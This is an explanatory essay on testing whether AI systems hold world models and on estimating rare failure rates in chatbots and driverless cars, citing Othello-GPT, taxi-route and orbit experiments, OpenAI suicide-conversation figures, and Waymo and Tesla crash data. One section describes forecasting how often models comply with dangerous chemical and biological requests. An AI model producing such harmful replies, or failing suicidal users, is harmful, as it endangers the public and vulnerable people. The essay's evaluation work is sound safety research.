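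Block imagines a machine that could reply sensibly to anything for an hour. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. Block compares it to a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The player's brilliant moves are not evidence that the player is brilliant. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

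*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. For someone testing a real system, the size of the machine's list of conversations matters more than this disagreement. If each word of a thousand-word conversation could be followed by only ten others, there would be 10^1000 conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. No language model can store such a list, so a model that converses well must use something much more compact. Block showed that good replies do not guarantee understanding, and experiments are needed to find out which compact rules a given network has learned.

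### The Othello board inside a network

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello, in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, such as C5 or D6, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

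Memorisation could not explain this result. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers trained another copy of the model without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time on ordinary test games, including those that opened with C5.

They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The probe misread only 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misread 26.2% on an untrained network, which shows that the probe was not computing the board from the moves by itself.

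A network can contain information that has no effect on what it does, so Li and colleagues also adjusted the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal with that disc flipped. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that the network used its representation of the board.

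Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe because simpler linear ones misread more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network encoded discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and that a simple probe could read this code. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong code. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

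Othello-GPT, the possible exception that Marcus allows, meets the broader definition of a world model because it represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves in games it has never seen. But the result depends on the training games. A copy that Li and colleagues trained on championship games chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues tested this copy and one trained on random games. The championship copy usually failed to treat different openings alike when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced unexpected moves, it broke down immediately, while the copy trained on random games continued almost perfectly.

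### Taxi routes through Manhattan

MIT's report about driving directions in New York was based on Vafa and colleagues' main experiment. They represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links, and trained language models on routes written as a start, a destination and a list of turns. Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks through the streets. Nearly 100% of the turns the models predicted were legal. The shortest-route model found the shortest route for 97% of trips that were not in its training data.

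The researchers then tested whether each model accepts the same continuations for two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal from both, so a model with a perfect map would score 1. The random-walk model scored 0.50 and the shortest-route model 0.10.

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To test whether occasional errors could have caused this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

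In the last test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as a closed road might force a driver to take a different turn. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid in 2024.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
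| 75% | 0% | 74% |

In a harsher version, the forced turn was always the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. When each turn had a 1% chance of being forced, 66% of the shortest-route model's routes remained valid. The shortest routes in the training data have about 40 turns, so about a third of trips that long would contain at least one forced turn. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single forced turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

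The shortest-route model is the clearest experimental case of excellent performance in common situations hiding a bad rule. Someone who tested it only on normal trips would not have expected it to get lost after one closed road.

### A good map and a lost position

A model that produces routes implying an impossible map either contains a bad map or contains a good one but tracks its position incorrectly. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is how well the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. For example, a tired person may garble a sentence despite knowing the grammar.

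Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate internal map in the random-walk model. The model had a distinct pattern of internal activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections these patterns gave the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used these patterns, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been correct from that intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and it did so in only 8% of trials when the researchers inserted the pattern for a random intersection instead.

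The model made illegal turns because it stopped representing the taxi's position reliably. It stores more than 4,500 intersection patterns in a small space, so they overlap. When a taxi has made at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left, the pattern for its real position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can outweigh it. The model then picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Positions that met both conditions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map.

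When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct pattern, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate in the harshest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the rides in that test still failed, so either strengthening the pattern only partly fixed the problem or something else was also going wrong. But the experiment does show that, at least for this model, an impossible drawn map does not imply an impossible internal one.

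By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could still reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from a model trained on shortest routes and 17.1% from one trained on slightly varied shortest routes. Both models did represent the direction of the destination and used it to choose turns, so a world model can be partial, capturing direction without a decent street map.

Random walks seem to have produced better maps because they cover turns that an efficient driver never takes. The random-walk training set was also much larger, with 91 million routes versus 2.9 million shortest routes, so variety may not be the whole reason, but the Othello results also suggest that it helps. Recordings of competent drivers have the same weakness as efficient taxi routes, since competent drivers rarely get into the situations a car most needs to recover from.

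The distinction between competence and performance is easily abused to excuse any failure, since someone can always claim that the system understood but slipped. Beckmann and colleagues justified that claim by finding the map, showing that the model used it, and reducing the errors by strengthening the weak part. Without such evidence, a failure should count against competence.

A good map that the car fails to use is no better for a passenger than a bad one, but an engineer has to fix the two problems differently. A model that loses its place may need training on long, roundabout trips, while a model without a map has to learn the streets.

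### Ellipses or forces

Vafa and a partly different group of colleagues ran a similar test on the motion of planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a small number of examples of the gravitational force on a planet and trained it further to predict the rest. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics from the orbits, this should have been easy, because the force follows from the masses and the distance between the bodies:

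force ∝ mass of planet × mass of sun / distance²

The model's predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fit them, and it found a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. When they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method, the same search recovered Newton's law every time, so the search itself was working.

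The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three commercial language models from 2025. Each model received a planet's path and the force on the planet at ten of 450 moments, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the results were poor. The test is weak evidence, because it covered only five solar systems and the instructions did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. It shows that the models did not recognise a familiar law in unlabelled numbers, which is harder than applying the law when asked.

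Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the main failure to how the 2025 study represented positions. That study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. The network never fully learned this, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces.

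Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary numerical coordinates instead, with some noise added during training to stop small errors from growing. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two, because over a short time step:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A linear probe could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from the network given two past positions, with an R² of 0.999 (1 is a perfect fit). For the network given 100 past positions, the R² for the force was only about 0.9, but the probe could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly. The first network worked roughly as Newton did, using the force. The second, which made more accurate predictions, worked roughly as Kepler did, by fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along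 it.

Kepler's ellipses correctly describe a single planet orbiting a sun, so the network that used them did have a world model, though not the force-based one that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. Both models make the same predictions for every ordinary orbit. If another star passed close by, however, the planet would leave its ellipse, and only the force-based model could predict its path. Before concluding that a system has no world model, a tester therefore has to consider what other model would have worked equally well in training.

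### Defining a concept and using it

Language models can be tested in words, most obviously by asking them for an explanation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this works for people because they misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and it can then answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

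Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to use the concept. The models failed 40% of the time at producing an example, and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example, compared with 50% for guessing. (The paper reports the 27% figure as 0.55 because it rescales the errors so that guessing counts as 1.) In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that did not follow it, and then correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

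Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a correct example 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62% of the time, so the failure rate is not a fixed property of language models. All seven models tested are well behind those of late 2026. People who can define the sunk-cost fallacy also sometimes miss it in a story, especially in the Reddit posts used for the psychology questions. The models' failure rates would be easier to interpret alongside those of people who had given equally good definitions.

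The gap between defining a concept and using it still matters when judging chatbots. ChatGPT used a clinical term for Adam Raine's state. A person's use of that term would be good evidence that they knew what to do next, but a language model's use of it is much weaker evidence, so a tester has to look at the replies that follow.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed answer

Another way to tell which of two rules a system follows is to change a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better by switching. If the doors are glass and the contestant has picked the car, switching is a mistake. A system that works through the situation will notice this, unlike one that has only learned the usual answer.

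Mitchell describes how researchers at Apple used a version of this method. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In school problems, though, a number after "but" usually has to be subtracted, and subtracting 5 here gives 185. According to Mitchell, the Apple researchers found in 2025 that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the original problems.

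The kind of error matters more than the drop in the score. If the wrong answers cluster at 185, the result of subtracting the five small kiwis, the models are applying a pattern from other problems. If the wrong answers are scattered, the longer text may simply have made the problem harder. A fair test would also include a version with an equally long addition that contains no number. It would give all the versions to people as well, since some pupils would also subtract the five kiwis.

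These results go out of date quickly, as o1's gains on McCoy and colleagues' rare tasks showed. Once a puzzle is well known because models fail it, its altered version also gets into the training data. Testers should therefore write new alterations for each new model, and should not assume that a 2025 score holds for 2026 models.

### Uneven ability

Mitchell uses results like these to explain what people in AI call "jagged intelligence". A person who can solve hard mathematical problems can almost certainly solve easy ones. But AI systems do extremely well on some problems and fail on others that look similar to us. Mitchell attributes this unevenness to how the systems learn. Language models are trained to predict text, while people explore the world, act on it and care about what happens. Mitchell concludes only that whatever world models these systems have, they "are not like ours".

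This claim is weaker than Marcus's, and the experiments support it better. Othello-GPT tracks the board as "mine" and "yours", one taxi model tracks direction but represents hardly any streets, and one orbit model uses ellipses where a physicist would use forces. Each has some model of its world but fails where a person would not expect it to. The experiments provide less evidence about Mitchell's explanation. Changing the training routes or the number of past positions changed what these networks learned, without giving them bodies or motivations.

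Uneven ability can also be used to explain any result, good or bad. The idea is useful only when it lets researchers predict where a model will do badly, as Beckmann and colleagues could for taxis far from their destination late in a long ride.

People also fail in rare situations, but they tend to do so because they are tired, distracted or short of time. A driver may hit an overturned truck at 2:30 a.m., but a driver who is awake and looking ahead doesn't usually mistake a truck for an empty road. A second look often corrects a human mistake, so a tester can check whether a system fails in the same way by giving it more time, a clearer view or a reminder to check its answer. If the system then gets the case right, the failure resembles a human lapse. If it repeats the same mistake, it probably has the wrong rule.

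### A test for the overturned truck

Tesla or a regulator could settle part of the argument about the Fontana crash by applying these methods to the software the car was running. Marcus says that such systems lack the rule "don't run into big things". To test this, an engineer could place a series of large objects in the same lane, at the same distance and in the same light, such as an upright truck, an overturned one, a boat, a pile of mattresses and a fallen sign. Some should be objects that never appeared in the training data.

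If the software brakes for the upright truck and drives into the others, it has learned a list of familiar objects, and Marcus and Koopman are right about it. If it brakes for all of them, it has learned something close to the rule, and the crash needs another explanation, such as a badly calibrated camera. If it fails to brake for the boat but a probe shows that it registered the space ahead as occupied, the engineer should look at what happens between detection and braking, as investigators had to in Tempe.

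The same series of objects should include some that the car ought to drive over or past, such as a plastic bag, a shadow or a picture of a truck on a billboard, because otherwise a car that brakes for everything would pass the test.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence against the claim that networks fail far from their training data comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day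 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, 2026) reports that an outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it.

Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so Claude can't have copied the proof from its training data. Levent Alpöge contributed but did not supply the whole argument. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The popular version of Marcus's first step is false as a general rule if "far from the training examples" means a problem nobody has solved.

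A network that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not contradict Marcus's 1998 result, which concerns only inputs with a feature that never appeared in training. A new proof consists mostly of familiar symbols, definitions and kinds of step in a new combination. But this distinction weakens the wider argument, because an overturned truck is also a new combination of familiar shapes and shades. If networks can handle new combinations well enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, novelty alone does not explain why a car would hit the truck.

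Marcus could also point out that Lean manipulates symbols by exact rules, so Claude and Lean together look like the hybrid he recommends. That is a fair point about reliability but a less convincing one about discovery, since somebody or something still has to propose the good steps after Lean rejects the bad ones.

Mathematics has an advantage over driving and conversation because a computer can check the answers. Suppose a model proves a difficult step in only one attempt out of 100. With 500 independent attempts and a checker, it has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one correct proof, and the failed attempts waste only computing time. A car that responded correctly to a strange obstacle in one attempt out of 100 would crash the other 99 times. The proof therefore shows what Claude can do at its best, but not whether it is reliable enough for situations where safety depends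 on every attempt.

The second advantage is that a model can practice on far more mathematical problems than people have ever written down, because a computer can generate them without limit and mark the answers instantly. Claude's training may therefore have included a great deal of mathematics that no person has read, which makes it harder to judge how far the Riemann hypothesis is from that training.

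These advantages explain how a system that often makes mistakes can still produce a flawless proof. But there are so many possible proofs that random attempts would never have found this one, and the checker rejects even nearly correct steps. Claude must have had some grasp of which ideas were promising in a problem that everyone else had failed to solve. That grasp seems to be a good internal model of the mathematics, even if the same system has a poor model of something else.

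Driving is harder to practice and check automatically than theorem proving, but easier than talking to a suicidal person. A simulator can give a car millions of hours of practice and record every collision, but only with the obstacles and physics its designers included. No program can check a chatbot's reply to a suicidal person the way Lean checks a proof, and the chatbot cannot take back a bad reply.

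## Estimating the rate of rare failures

Evaluating a driving system or language model requires knowing how often it fails as well as what it can do at its best. The rate of rare failures is hard to estimate because a test of ordinary size will usually contain none, whether the true rate is tolerable or far too high.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in every trial, and one trial doesn't affect another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open is the one at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

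(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 / n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For example, a system that fails 3% of the time passes 100 trials in a row about once in 20 attempts.

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, since a clean record fits a rate of zero even better. It holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one message provide much less evidence than a thousand messages from different people, and a thousand laps of one block provide little evidence about how a car will drive in the rest of the city.

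### How many miles show that a car is safe

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

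That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating their rate to within 20% of the true value requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. The table gives their figures for deaths and for more common events, all at 95% confidence.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
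|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Companies can therefore measure crashes and injuries on the road in a reasonable time, but deaths only with very large fleets.

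Claims based on much less driving are still common. In July 2026, Tesla's AI chief cited more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a rate of up to 7.9 notable incidents per million miles. Human drivers in four US cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles on ordinary streets. At that rate, they would drive 380,000 miles without such a crash about a fifth of the time. So even if "notable" covered every crash a person would report to the police, the record would not show that Tesla's robotaxis crash less often than people do.

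One objection to the RAND calculation is that it treats the car's mileage as the only thing known about it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers by a researcher who reworked the problem with colleagues, argues that no company would build a car without taking many precautions first, and that the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

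Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that their car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and see a 10% chance that it is ten times the human rate. At the lower rate, the car would have a 97% chance of driving 27.5 million miles, a tenth of RAND's figure, without a death. At the higher rate, the chance would be only 5%. Driving that far without a death would therefore raise the engineers' confidence from 90% to more than 99%. But the result depends heavily on the initial 90%, and an outsider who doesn't trust the company's tests has no reason to start there. The researcher accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

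### What 1,000 clean conversations show

The same rule applies to chatbots. If a company tests a chatbot on 1,000 conversations with suicidal users and finds no harmful reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

Whether 0.3% is a lot depends on how many such conversations take place. OpenAI's October 2025 figure of 0.15% of weekly users counts only people whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For a service with 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's size at the time, that is 1.2 million people. If each has one such conversation a week, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,600 failures a week. To lower the upper bound to one failure a week, the company would need about 3.6 million test conversations without a failure.

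A company can get around part of this problem by testing the cases most likely to go wrong. OpenAI's test on suicide and self-harm contains more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. Such a test finds failures far more efficiently than a random sample. But as OpenAI points out, the test's failure rate is not the rate in ordinary use. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how common the hard cases are.

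OpenAI also reported that replies falling short of its policies on suicide and self-harm had become about 65% less frequent in real use, but it gave neither the old rate nor the new one. With 1.2 million conversations a week, a 65% reduction would leave 42,000 with such replies if the old rate was 10%, but 420 if it was 0.1%.

### Why rare messages are hard to count

OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This figure can't be calculated from the 0.15% of users, because someone who sends 500 messages in a week and mentions a suicide plan in one of them is included in the 0.15% but adds only one message to the 0.05%. The message estimate also includes implicit signs, which the user estimate leaves out.

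OpenAI warns that both figures may change materially, because with events this rare "even small differences in how we measure them can have a significant impact". Small differences matter because the base rate, the share of all messages that really show such signs, is so low. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the messages that show them (its sensitivity) and ignores 99% of those that don't (its specificity). In a million messages, 500 would be real cases.

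| Type of message | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal thoughts | 495 | 5 | 500 |
| No such signs | 9,995 | 989,505 | 999,500 |
| Total | 10,490 | 989,510 | 1,000,000 |

Only 495 of the 10,490 alarms, or about 5%, are correct. The detector is wrong about just 1% of harmless messages, but harmless messages outnumber harmful ones 2,000 to 1. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even an accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

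Using the share of flagged messages to estimate the true share would give 1.05%, which is 21 times too high. Correcting for false alarms requires knowing their rate very precisely. If the specificity were 98.95% instead of 99%, there would be about 500 more false alarms, as many as there are real cases.

Reviewers can estimate how many alarms are correct by reading a sample of them. Estimating how many cases the detector misses is much harder, because the five missed messages are spread among nearly a million unflagged messages. A reviewer would have to read about 200,000 of these, on average, to find one missed message.

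How much the false alarms matter depends on what they trigger. Showing a crisis line's number to 20 people who don't need it for every person who does is a minor problem, but sending the police to 20 homes by mistake is a serious one. If a second detector had the same accuracy and its mistakes were independent of the first's, about 83% of the messages that both flagged would be real cases. In practice, two programs trained on similar text will often wrongly flag the same song lyrics or the same school essay on *Romeo and Juliet*.

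Repeated alarms about one person are also much stronger evidence than a single alarm. A user who sends 200 harmless messages a week would set off this imaginary detector about twice a week. The Raines' complaint alleges that their son's messages were setting off more than 20 alarms a week by April 2025. That many would be very hard to explain by chance, although the accuracy of OpenAI's actual software is not public.

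### Forecasting failures from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also measure how close each trial came to failing, which lets them learn more from a small test.

A language model may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. An ordinary test samples only one reply, so it would probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the request's elicitation probability, the probability that a sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can differ greatly between two requests that both pass the ordinary test. To estimate it, they either generate many replies or calculate the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

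The forecast itself takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each request in a sample of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest values and convert each into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare they are (one request in 100, one in 1,000) and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

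The straight line means that each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −ln p for the worst request shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. That last request would produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, which is a practical danger, even though no request in the original test had a probability above 1 in 10,000.

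The justification for the line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the data look like, and one of these gives the straight line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written requests for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, because they make a model look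 safer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test with no failures gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, not a forecast. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key words. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

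The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply among all requests:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful reply across many requests can be high even if no single request is likely to produce one. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers adapt their requests to the model. The forecast also uses only ten values, so an unlucky sample can distort it, and the sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their sample, but going from 1,000 requests to the billions that a large service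 handles would span at least six.

Nobody seems to have published such a forecast for conversations about suicide. It would be harder to make than one for chemical recipes because no keyword marks a harmful reply, so another program would probably have to grade hundreds of thousands of replies. If that program wrongly marked 1% of good replies as harmful, an elicitation probability of one in 1,000 would be indistinguishable from zero. Testing only short conversations would also violate the method's main assumption, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long ones.

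### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven far enough to be compared with human drivers, at least on crashes and injuries. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers an earlier 50 million miles. It is an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The rates in the table are per million miles, and both sources leave out freeways.

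| Type of crash | Source | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious enough to report to police | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| With an injury | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| With an injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| With an air bag going off in any vehicle | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| With a serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

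These are large differences, and two groups with different interests and methods found nearly the same reduction in injury crashes. But each comparison depends on choices that could have reversed or exaggerated the result.

Differences in reporting rules distort comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers the most. Until June 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, however slight, while people report fewer than half of their crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in the IIHS study period, or about 7.4 per million miles. Comparing that directly with the human rate of 4.06 would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as people. Teoh and colleagues therefore read every crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes, including every "maybe".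 These judgements are subjective, but the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded well over a hundred crashes to erase Waymo's advantage.

Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) attributes 736 reported crashes to Waymo, but that is the total for every company in the study, and only 488 of them were Waymo's.

The two rows on injuries show how much the human benchmark can vary. Waymo's figure for human drivers is two and a half times the IIHS figure because Waymo adds an allowance for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo's rate for its own cars is also higher because it counts any alleged injury. Each source is internally consistent, but comparing Waymo's figure of 0.67 for its cars with the IIHS figure of 1.49 for human drivers would show a reduction of only 55%.

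Road type also affects the comparison. The IIHS researchers removed freeways, where 22% of human crashes happened, from the human figures because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study. They could not adjust for speed limits in the same way. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, so Waymo may have done more of its driving on slow streets.

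Empty cars also lower the injury rate. In 31 of the 64 crashes, nobody was in the Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are still driven empty, according to Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because air bags go off whether or not anyone is sitting behind them, and air-bag crashes fell just as much as injury crashes.

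Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure is enough only if nobody has died in any crash involving the cars.

### Austin and Atlanta

Results for single cities can easily mislead in either direction when the sample is small. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate. But according to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and the rate is based on two crashes. With so few crashes, the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.4 to 13 per million miles, or from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports an injury crash rate there 84% below the human benchmark.

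In Atlanta, by contrast, Waymo lists its rate of serious-injury crashes as 100% lower than the human rate because it has had none. But it has driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Waymo has also had none in Los Angeles, which is strong evidence that its rate there is lower than the human rate, because people would have had about ten over the 67 million miles it has driven.

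### Tesla's figures

No comparable rate exists for Tesla's robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues had to restrict their comparison to Waymo because other companies publish little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to.

Estimating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says that the Cybercab, a car built to run without a driver, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Human drivers have eight police-reported crashes in about two million miles. The Cybercabs did worse than people if they drove much less than that and the crashes were serious enough to report, but they may have done better if most of the crashes were minor.

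There are more data on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but they measure the driver and the software together, because a human sits at the wheel and prevents some of the crashes that the software would have caused. The crash rate can therefore be low even if the software alone would be dangerous, and it can rise without any change in the software if drivers pay less attention. Tesla counts only crashes that happen while the system is on or within five seconds after it turns off, which lowers the rate further.

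The mix of roads is changing too. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% in November 2025 to 42% in October 2026. If FSD crashed three times as often per mile off the highway as on it, this shift would raise its average crash rate by about 7%, even with no change in the rate on either type of road.

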